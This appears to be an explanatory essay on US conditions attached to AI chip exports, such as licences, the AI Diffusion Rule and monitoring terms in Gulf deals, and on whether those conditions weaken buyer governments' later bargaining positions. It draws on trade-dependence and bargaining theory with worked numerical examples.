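# Whether conditions attached to AI compute exports to allied governments constrain their later negotiating positions

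## What the United States asks of governments that buy AI chips

AI chips are high-performance processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The processing power they supply, mostly from data centres that hold thousands of them, is called compute. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and the United States government decides which foreign buyers may have them. It often attaches conditions, which are things a buyer or its government must do, or refrain from doing, to obtain chips or keep using them. Many friendly governments have accepted such conditions, and analysts disagree about whether doing so weakens them in later negotiations with the United States, over chips or other matters.

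Governments want AI chips for economic and military reasons. Advanced models can help with medicine and climate modelling, and they can also support weapons design, cyber operations and mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, described both kinds of use in its first worldwide scheme for AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A country without many chips can still use foreign models over a network, but it cannot train a leading model of its own, because that takes a large cluster of chips running together, which few countries have. Over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States in early 2025, according to industry data in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington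 think tank.

### How an export licence works

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, but US export law still applies when a buyer in Malaysia or France orders them. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or tools, and advanced chip factories depend on all three. In January 2025 BIS widened the rule's reach for AI chips from a list of countries to the whole world. The worldwide reach is still in force, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although BIS has since repealed most of the measure that introduced it.

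A sale that falls under US law does not always need a licence. Where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one, the exporter applies and names the buyer, the destination and the quantity. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, starting from a fixed policy for that type of sale: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case review. This starting point can matter more than the details of the application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which opened a trade that had been almost closed.

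In the same measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security set detailed licence terms. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. No ally has to meet these particular terms, but conditions on compute typically govern the use of chips as well as their delivery. The screening duty, for example, applies for as long as the buyer rents out the chips.

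Exporters can avoid case-by-case applications in two ways. A licence exception lets them ship without applying if the sale meets published criteria. They can also ship under a standing authorisation to a "validated end user", a company that BIS has vetted in advance. Under the 2025 framework, ordinary licences generally lasted one year, and the exporter had to show a firm purchase order. A government with a ten-year plan for data centres therefore cannot secure access to chips for the whole plan at once. Its companies need new approval for each large order and each new generation of chips, and Washington can change its terms each time.

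### Five kinds of condition

Security and reporting conditions require a buyer to guard the chips and account for them. The best-documented case comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the AI company G42 in April 2024. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US and Emirati governments helped negotiate the agreement behind the deal, but only the two companies are parties to it. The agreement commits them to follow US export law and raise their security standards, and a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take disputes to arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts.

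The second kind of condition limits Chinese access to the chips, whether through diversion (passing controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them) or remote access over a network. Microsoft has said that under the same agreement G42 would check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. G42 also removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and sold its stakes in Chinese firms. Chavez describes these steps as voluntary corporate decisions that went beyond the agreement, while the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) presents them as part of what G42 gave in exchange for Nvidia chips after months of negotiation. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that knows what the US government wants can act before being formally asked. A list of formal conditions therefore probably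 understates what buyers give up.

Investment in the United States is harder to document as a condition. In July 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE's government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that the department's notice mentioned Emirati direct investment in the United States of more than $1 trillion. The notice also cited decades of joint work against Iran and the UAE's part in that year's war. This is evidence that officials counted investment in a buyer's favour, but it doesn't show that they required a given sum in return for the chips.

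Washington has also asked governments to bring their own laws into line with American ones. In January 2025 the White House offered to double the chip allowance of any government that signed an arrangement aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The legal text was narrower, referring only to assurances that the government would protect the chips in keeping with US national security interests. Unlike export controls and technology security, clean energy policy has no obvious bearing on whether chips reach unauthorized users. Its inclusion in the White House's summary suggests that officials already saw chip access as a way to pursue wider policy goals.

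Technical monitoring, the fifth kind, lets American officials or companies see what the chips are doing. In October 2025, Chavez described a preliminary deal that reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year, about 400,000 of them for American firms operating there. The expected licence terms included activity logs, auditable systems and a US right of inspection. Saudi Arabia could expect similar terms. These terms all depend on people keeping records and letting inspectors in. A hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports on, limits or verifies its use, could automate some of this monitoring.

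### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025 Washington mostly negotiated such terms one deal at a time. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first attempt at a general scheme. It grew partly out of the G42 talks, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had frustrated most of those involved and convinced officials that they could not repeat such negotiations for every country. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

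Eighteen allies and partners could buy without any limit on quantity: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Sales to them were nearly unrestricted, and the White House announced that "no restrictions" applied, but each buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models, without permission from BIS. BIS kept its existing strict controls for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau.

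Most countries fell between these two groups, and each faced a national cap. BIS set it at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. One H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison, scores a little over 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country in total from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. Officials would presume approval for exports up to the cap and refuse any beyond it. A government that gave Washington the assurances described above could have its cap raised to about 100,000 H100s.

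Because the cap measured performance, it allowed fewer chips as they improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s matched the performance of about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its newer GB300s. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a data-centre campus announced four months later, called for around 100,000 GB300s.

A company from a capped country could get more chips by becoming a validated end user. By the end of 2027 it could hold the equivalent of 320,000 H100s, or roughly 84,000 GB300s, in any one country. To qualify, it had to meet many requirements on cybersecurity, staff vetting, supply chains and record-keeping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists FedRAMP High among them, the strictest US government security standard for cloud services. BIS also encouraged these companies to have their government give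 its assurances first, so a private company's order could depend on a promise by the state.

American cloud companies could obtain a worldwide version of this status, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. BIS set the caps for validated companies to keep their clusters about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The scheme therefore gave governments in the middle group a way to obtain more chips but did not guarantee them equal standing. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

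### Country groups, allies and partners

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country's group strongly affects whether an exporter needs a licence. Group D lists countries of concern by type of risk: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. A country can be in more than one of these subgroups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain countries that Washington trusts more, and those in A:5 get better treatment than those in A:6.

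Countries can move between export-control groups. BIS took Cambodia out of D:5 to match a State Department rule of November 2025, and the UAE became the first Arab state in A:5 in July 2026, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (Gulf News, 2026). Licensing also depends on where the buyer has its headquarters. A company headquartered in China needs a licence even for a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

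These groups do not match the distinction between allies and partners. A treaty ally, such as Japan, South Korea or a NATO member, has a formal defence commitment with the United States. A partner cooperates with the United States without one. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia and India are partners, though news reports often call some of them allies.

The Diffusion Rule did not divide countries strictly by alliance. The 18 countries exempt from its cap included Taiwan and Ireland, neither of which has a defence treaty with the United States. The cap applied to 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. CSIS inferred that officials had considered both alliance and whether a country's export controls and enforcement resembled America's.

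A treaty ally relies on the United States for its defence as well as its chips, so if it gives way in a trade dispute, its need for chips may have had little to do with the decision.

### What would count as a constraint

A government's negotiating position is what it can expect to get from a negotiation, given each side's walk-away payoff, which is what that side gets if the talks fail. Leverage is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more from failure. A condition on chip exports is a constraint only if it weakens the buying government's position in later negotiations. Accepting the condition does not by itself show this, since it may simply be what the government agreed to in exchange for the chips.

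Suppose a government lets American inspectors into a new data centre in return for 50,000 chips. Two years later, it drops a tax on American technology companies because it fears being refused its next licence. This would be an example of issue linkage, the tactic of making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. The inspections might also become the starting point for the government's next chip agreement, with new demands on top, or Washington might present the same inspection clause to a neighbouring country as its standard terms. Both would be precedent effects, in which terms accepted in one agreement influence the demands made in a later one.

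Finally, the government may drop a demand it had planned to make, such as the right to buy Chinese equipment for the same site. This is the hardest sign to observe. Researchers can compare the clauses of two agreements or date a tax repeal, but a demand that nobody made does not appear in the final text. To find one, they need an earlier draft, a public promise that quietly disappeared, or an official willing to talk. Finding few dropped demands is therefore weak evidence that governments dropped few. Even when researchers find one, the government may have changed its mind for its own reasons.

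### Main events, January 2025 to November 2026

- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with most duties due to begin on 15 May.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- May 2025: The United States and the UAE launch an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs an order promoting exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.
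- 21 October 2025: The Commerce Department launches the American AI Exports Program under that order, as the law firm Baker Botts records.
- 26 October 2025: Trump signs trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).
- 15 January 2026: BIS ends the presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China and Macau.
- April 2026: Commerce invites industry groups to propose export packages, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*.
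- 31 May 2026: Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate.
- 10 July 2026: Commerce frees the UAE's government and approved companies from licensing for AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule on remote access takes effect, repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for five countries.

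## The view that conditions weaken a buyer's later position

A government that fills its data centres with American chips gives Washington something to withhold. In a dispute over tariffs or technology regulation, its ministers have to consider how the dispute might affect their next export licence. Conditions can weaken the buyer's position further. American officials learn from the required reports how much the buyer relies on the chips, and a ban on Chinese equipment removes alternative suppliers. People who hold this view include Americans who want their government to use this leverage and people in buying countries who want protection from it.

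### The American case for using chips as leverage

In May 2025, President Trump agreed to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published afterwards on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, argues that only the United States could supply such chips in the numbers both countries wanted, because export controls on chipmaking tools held back Chinese producers. Washington could therefore make continued access depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. It could also press Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. At the time, an Emirati government platform ran on Tencent Cloud, and Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

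The article also gives a reason to repeat such demands. The Chinese holdings that G42 gave up in 2024 passed to a new investment vehicle controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. Because a buyer can keep a promise formally but not in substance, an American negotiator has reason to hold back the next licence as leverage.

That next licence is central to the advice of two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, call the threat of refusing future licences the government's "strongest tool" for enforcing its terms, since AI chips last only three to five years. They concede that foreign governments will want to avoid giving Washington such a hold over them, and they recommend insisting on it anyway. Most of their proposed terms concern the security of the chips,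 but they add a list of requests on "unrelated issues" that Washington could make of the Gulf states:

- an end to joint military exercises with China
- limits on support for armed proxies
- support for American positions at the United Nations
- better access for US forces
- lower tariffs on American goods

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a broader version of the policy, in which Washington would require licences for every country by default and relax them in exchange for concessions on tariffs, military spending or the regulation of American technology companies. A partner such as India might have to lower trade barriers and buy American oil and gas instead of Russian. To preserve leverage, the article also suggests telling governments that they can move into a more favoured export group without specifying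 which reforms are required, which would leave buyers unable to tell when they had conceded enough.

The article recommends such bargaining only with a few countries that might otherwise lean towards China, and general rules for most others. It argues that American officials could not negotiate dozens of separate deals at once and might overestimate how much other governments value AI. These proposals, which buyers' governments can also read, show that informed Americans regard chip access as a fair thing to trade for a tariff cut or a UN vote. They come from analysts outside government, so they aren't evidence that Washington has made such demands.

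### The fear in buying countries

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), written at the University of Surrey, applies the same reasoning to access to the most capable AI models, from the perspective of Britain, a NATO ally. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote it after June 2026, when a US licensing order led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. They argue that because Washington can restore access selectively, it can ask governments to accept conditions "as the price of continuity", such as limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments and purchasing decisions that suit the United States. In this case, the buyer is already dependent and accepts new terms to keep the access it has.

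Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". Britain can pay for supercomputers and train specialists, but only Washington can guarantee it continued access to American models. They advise governments to seek, preferably as a group, published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. A government that follows this advice has to negotiate for protection with the state whose leverage worries it, and may have to make other concessions in return.

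Proponents of this view cite satellite navigation as evidence that the fear of a cut-off is serious. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, to protect themselves against a cut-off that might never have come.

The argument needs adjusting for chips, because a company can switch off a hosted model within days, while a chip in a foreign data centre normally keeps running after the United States refuses the next licence. The buyer's loss grows gradually as its chips age and its competitors install newer ones, so it has time to respond. A long refusal could still do great damage.

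### Trade dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the underlying theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its weaker neighbours. If two countries stopped trading, both would lose, but rarely equally. A large economy may lose little if its trade with a small one ends, while the small one loses goods or customers it cannot replace. The government that would lose less can use the prospect of ending trade to win concessions.

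Hirschman called this the "influence effect". *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* describes how the idea has returned to the centre of research on economic power after decades of neglect. Hirschman thought that ordinary trade between a rich country and a poor one already created this power, whether or not anyone planned it, so the effect doesn't require a hostile government.

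Governments can also build up this power on purpose. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) argues that any state can interrupt trade because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms, and that states adjust their trade to gain more of this power when they expect disputes. Chip sales fit the pattern well. If Washington blocks a sale while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else, but the original buyer may find nothing comparable. The buyer's government would then lose much more than Washington.

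### A bargaining example

Suppose a buyer's government and the United States are negotiating over a tax on technology companies. An agreement would be worth 100 units in total. If the talks failed, each side would get 30 units, its walk-away payoff. The agreement would therefore give the two sides 40 units more than the 60 they would get without it.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict the split: choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their walk-away payoffs. If they can divide the total freely, the product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gets its walk-away payoff plus half of the extra value, or 30 + 20 = 50.

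Now suppose that the buyer depends on American chips, and both governments believe that failed talks would lead to a chip cut-off with probability *p*. A cut-off would cost the buyer *a* and the United States *u*. Failure has become worse for both of them:

- The buyer's walk-away payoff is 30 − *pa*.
- The United States' walk-away payoff is 30 − *pu*.
- The extra value from agreeing is 100 − (30 − *pa*) − (30 − *pu*), or 40 + *p*(*a* + *u*).

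The buyer still gets its walk-away payoff plus half of the extra value:

(30 − *pa*) + [40 + *p*(*a* + *u*)]/2 = 50 − *p*(*a* − *u*)/2

The buyer gives up half the difference between what it expects to lose from a cut-off and what the United States expects to lose. With *a* = 20, *u* = 5 and *p* = 1, meaning that a cut-off is certain if the talks fail, the walk-away payoffs fall to 10 for the buyer and 25 for the United States. An agreement now creates 65 units of extra value. Each side gains 32.5, which leaves the buyer with 42.5 and the United States with 57.5. The buyer therefore loses 7.5 units in a negotiation about tax. If both sides put the chance of a cut-off at one in five, the buyer loses 1.5.

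Conditions can weaken the buyer's position without anyone making a threat, because the result depends on what the two governments believe would happen if talks failed, and they can work that out without discussing it. Because they reach an agreement, nobody cuts off the supply. An outsider would see an ordinary compromise in which the buyer did slightly worse than it might have.

Research on sanctions supports part of this reasoning. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, because a target that is going to give way does better to do so before sanctions start. He found strong support for this in a statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory goals. But a dataset of threats leaves out cases in which nobody made a threat, so silent pressure is harder to count.

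The example so far measures the effect of depending on the chips. The effect of a condition depends on how it changes *p*, *a* or *u*. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is one half, which gives the buyer 46.25. Washington then requires the buyer to remove Chinese equipment, and without that fallback it would lose 30 in a cut-off instead of 20. Its share drops to 43.75, so the condition reduces its share by 2.5 units on top of the effect of its existing dependence. A reporting duty could raise *p* by giving officials more grounds for refusing a licence, or lower it if a clean record made refusal harder to justify. A smaller share of the tax agreement does not prove that buying the chips was a mistake, since they may be worth far more to the buyer than it loses.

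The calculation rests on the assumption that a failed tax negotiation puts the chips at risk, which bargaining theorists have questioned. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, Wagner (1988) showed that a less dependent state does not automatically gain political influence over a more dependent one. It must be able to trade economic benefits for political concessions so that both sides do better than they would by bargaining over the economic benefits alone. A state that has already used its full advantage to set the price can win concessions on another subject only by accepting a less favorable price.

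Chip sales may leave more room for such trades than most commerce does. Nvidia sets the price and keeps the money, while the US government controls the licence, so Washington keeps its leverage even when the price is high. The buyer may also care little about a UN vote that matters a good deal to American officials. In that case both governments could gain from exchanging the vote for a licence, and the exchange would be more a voluntary trade than a concession by the buyer.

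### Control of a network hub

Hirschman's theory concerned trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examined the global networks that carry money, goods and information. These networks tend to develop hubs through which much of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

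This can hurt allies as well as enemies. The article opens with the United States withdrawing from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restoring sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America, and they mattered largely because so much of world finance runs through the United States. European governments protested, and France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman".

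A state with a hub also needs domestic institutions that can put it to use. Farrell and Newman compared the messaging system that banks use for transfers with the internet. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could monitor financial messages and exclude others from the system. On the internet, the United States could get information from the companies at the hubs, but it lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out. American power therefore varied with law and organisation as well as the size of the American economy.

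AI chips appear to meet both requirements. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington the legal authority, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is the institution that uses it. The licence works as a chokepoint, while activity logs and inspections offer something like a panopticon. A buyer that accepts the licence and the monitoring gives American negotiators a way to hurt it and a better estimate of how much it would hurt. Applying the theory to chips extends it beyond Farrell and Newman's detailed cases, which were bank messages and internet traffic.

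Drezner's (2020) introduction to the subject in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* defined weaponized interdependence as using a network position to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". The last phrase is important because a hub gives its owner less power over countries that can leave the network.

### Why allies may concede more than adversaries

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that allies concede more readily to economic pressure than adversaries do. This is despite an ally having friends in the American government and little fear of attack, which might be expected to help it resist Washington. A government under economic pressure considers both what it would lose if the dispute dragged on and how conceding would affect later disputes. An adversary expects many later disputes and worries that any concession could strengthen its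 opponent and make it look weak, so it may accept heavy losses instead. An ally expects fewer disputes and gives more weight to its immediate losses.

The state applying the pressure makes a similar calculation. It will readily sanction an adversary, even at some cost to itself, but it will pressure an ally only if the ally stands to lose much more than it does. Drezner's model, an earlier form of which appeared in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), leads to these predictions:

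| Difference in costs | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | No attempt at pressure | Minor concessions |

Drezner illustrated the pattern with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until armies forced it out. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close partner without a mutual defence treaty, to stop new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, partly because of that refusal. The next government agreed to a freeze.

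Two cases prove little, but Drezner also ran statistical tests and studied Russia's pressure on the other former Soviet states. Russia was far stronger than any of them. It pressed its adversaries more often, but its allies conceded much more. Korea showed the same difference. South Korea, a treaty ally, gave up its nuclear weapons programme under American economic pressure, while North Korea made only limited concessions until Washington offered it benefits. The pressure on South Korea stayed secret until afterwards, and Drezner found that coercion between allies was generally less public. A thin public record of chip threats against allies is therefore roughly what the theory predicts, but the record would also be thin if no such threats had been made.

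According to the theory, allies give way because they don't expect to rely much on their later negotiating position, so they worry less about weakening it. An ally that accepts inspections or changes its export laws on that assumption could then face a series of disputes with a government that knows how much it depends on American chips. The ally would probably resist harder from then on, but the terms it had already accepted would remain.

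The model also implies limits on what Washington can expect. When the United States threatened foreign companies over their business with Cuba in the 1990s, the European Union's response raised the prospect of a trade war, and the Clinton administration agreed not to enforce the sanctions against European firms. A trade war would have hurt both sides badly, so the difference between their losses was too small to make pressure worthwhile.

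Drezner's theory gives a firmer prediction for Japan than for most of the governments that have negotiated individual chip deals. Most of the sanctions in the statistical tests date from the Cold War, when allies had a common enemy and strong reasons to settle their quarrels. Drezner also warned that the model is harder to apply to pairs of countries that are neither formal allies nor lasting rivals, which describes the United States' relationships with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia.

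### What the view must show

The bargaining formula depends on *a* − *u*, where *a* is what the buyer would lose from a cut-off and *u* is what the United States would lose. A large American share of the chip market is not enough to show that a buyer is dependent, because a government might buy every AI chip from American companies and still lose little if its economy made little use of them. Evidence of dependence would include projects that a refused licence would stop, and public services or companies that would suffer as a result. The evidence would also have to cover American losses, such as cancelled sales and idle data centres that US firms had built in the buyer's country.

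The licensing system makes a threat to cut off exports easier to believe, because officials can hold up an order by leaving an application unanswered. A buyer may otherwise doubt that Washington would cut it off over a tax, since doing so would also do the United States some harm. Any of the four departments that review an application can object or propose new conditions, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, and a disagreement among them can go as high as the president. A buyer whose order is late may not know whether it is being punished or whether the departments are arguing. That uncertainty can make a government cautious, but it also means that a delay during trade talks is poor evidence of pressure unless documents or officials connect the two.

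**A buyer that cannot switch quickly.** In the base example, a buyer that could replace enough of its lost supply to halve the damage would have *a* = 10, and its share would rise from 42.5 to 47.5. It gains this only if the replacement arrives before the shortage does serious harm. Existing chips keep working for several years, which gives the buyer some time, but a government that has promised a new data centre by a certain date may need its next shipment within months. If that government has to negotiate a trade dispute during those months, an alternative supplier that can't deliver for three years will do little to strengthen its position.

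## The view that the leverage fades or passes to the buyer

On this view, the seller has the most leverage before the first shipment. Its leverage then shrinks, and may even pass to the buyer's government. While the buyer waits for another supplier, American companies may be building data centres on its land, which they cannot move if relations worsen.

Several people who make this case are Americans worried about what their country could lose. Shortly before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Washington had, for the moment, the leverage "to drive a hard bargain". They also warned that large AI sites there could create a dependence like the one on Middle Eastern oil, which had pushed successive presidents to cater to the region's rulers. They recommend using future licences to enforce American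 terms, which is compatible with their warning because a government that expects its leverage to fade has good reason to use it early.

### Control of the site

Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), with mines and oil wells in mind. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between several countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes, add demands or nationalise the mine. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) sums up the host's attitude after the company arrives as "What have you done for me lately?" *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages. A host is more likely to reopen the terms if profits are unexpectedly high, or if local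 firms have learned enough to replace the foreign one.

After Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda got no compensation. Kennecott, another American company, had built alliances inside and outside Chile and recovered nearly the full value of its investment. The political scientist Theodore Moran concluded that companies could protect themselves by making a seizure more damaging to the host country.

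A data centre also ties up capital in one place. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition* that a host government can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and insist that data stay in the country. It has far less leverage over a company that serves its citizens from abroad. The paper compares hosts with the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argues that a country or bloc with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing capacity could do real damage if others believed it might switch that capacity off.

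Winter-Levy was blunter about the danger to Washington in an interview for Chow's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*, saying that much American computing power could end up in "a bunch of states that can wield leverage over U.S. foreign policy". According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, a dissatisfied Gulf government could freeze its payments, go back to Chinese companies or try to seize the chips.

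Hosts may also gain a claim on American protection. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if American companies concentrate their largest clusters abroad, the United States may have to make new commitments to defend them. Because moving the clusters would be expensive, Brookings expects any leverage hosts acquire to be hard to undo.

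The comparison with mines fails because chips soon need replacing, whereas copper in the ground keeps its value. Chips and servers make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. A government that seized one would own a building, a power connection and ageing processors, and it would need an American licence to replace the processors.

Research on Vernon's theory supports this objection. Eden and colleagues report that bargains in manufacturing, especially in high technology, mostly did not turn against the foreign company, because a host that wanted the next generation of technology still needed the firm that made it. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest before the foreign manufacturers arrived, and the manufacturers gained bargaining power once local suppliers and distributors relied on them. Home governments could also help companies. Oil companies defeated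 Canada's National Energy Program partly by enlisting the US government, and partly by moving their rigs out and cancelling new investments.

A host also does not necessarily control the computing power on its territory. *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, from the New York University research institute DRI, cites a study of 46 announced African AI projects worth $12.7 billion. The study found that physical investment was growing, but a few global technology firms still controlled the computing.

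The host's most durable asset is probably electricity. A site with a large power connection remains valuable after its first chips wear out, particularly if companies have to wait years for power elsewhere. Leverage could therefore shift repeatedly, towards the host while new chips are running and towards Washington as they near replacement. It is too early to tell whether this happens in the Gulf. According to The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, the most advanced American chips were still arriving there in November 2026, so the big new sites have yet to go through a replacement cycle.

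### Who would lose from a cut-off

A threat to refuse export licences is harder to believe when it would hurt American companies, and most of the chips in the preliminary UAE deal are meant for American firms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi is fifty times that size. Refusing a licence would be expensive even if it only delayed a site. In their model of an American data centre, a year's delay costs about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion.

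Washington might also lose help on other matters, such as its strategy towards Iran, in which Freifeld describes a growing role for the UAE.

These losses raise *u* in the earlier formula for the buyer's share, 50 − *p*(*a* − *u*)/2, while doubts about the threat lower *p*.

| Chance of a cut-off (*p*) | Buyer's loss (*a*) | American loss (*u*) | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 42.5 |
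| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 48.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 52.5 |

If the buyer thinks a cut-off is unlikely, it keeps most of what it would otherwise have conceded but still gets less than 50. It gets more than 50 only if the United States would lose more from a cut-off than the buyer would. The probability of a cut-off therefore affects how far from 50 the buyer ends up, but not whether it ends up above or below.

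Washington would hardly choose to lose 25 units to impose a loss of 20, so the last row makes more sense if Washington does not control the decision, for instance because the host would close the site itself if talks failed. Winter-Levy fears this situation.

The size of *u* depends on what Washington withholds. Shutting down a working data centre would cost its American operator a great deal, but refusing a licence affects only new chips, which could go elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that every major AI company was trying to buy all the chips it could find, and they named Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable places to build. In the later model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a data centre in the UAE is worth only about 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime than one in the United States. If a war delayed construction by six months and raised building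 and insurance costs, the Emirati site would be worth slightly less than the American one.

These figures cast doubt on the claim in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that the Gulf states are "increasingly indispensable" to the global expansion of AI, since a company choosing a site for its next data centre seems to have several good alternatives. But America's own advantage is fragile. In the model, a one-year delay to American projects drops the United States from second place to fifth among ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Local opposition could cause such delays. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Another survey found that opposition had risen from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. If American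 companies find it harder to build at home, a dispute with a host country abroad will do them more harm.

Washington could also refuse only the one-fifth of the Emirati chips meant for G42 and continue to license the American operators. Both sides would lose less than a full refusal would cause them to lose, but Washington's loss would probably shrink more than the buyer's, which would restore some of its leverage.

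Governments sometimes carry out a threat at a loss so that others will believe the next one. Suppose the United States would lose 25 units by cutting off one host while five other buyers watched. If it cut off any of those five, that buyer would lose 20 units and the United States would lose 5. Each buyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the United States would do it, so the United States can expect 51.5 units from a tax negotiation with any of them. If cutting off the first host convinced all five that the United States would certainly cut them off too, its share would rise to 57.5 units in each negotiation. The total gain of 30 units would exceed the 25 it lost.

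American policy towards China shows that Washington will accept commercial losses to keep its export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes supporters of strict controls as giving up Chinese revenue to protect the American lead in AI. Because China is a rival, this is weak evidence about how Washington would treat a friendly country with many American data centres.

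### The industry's argument about lost markets

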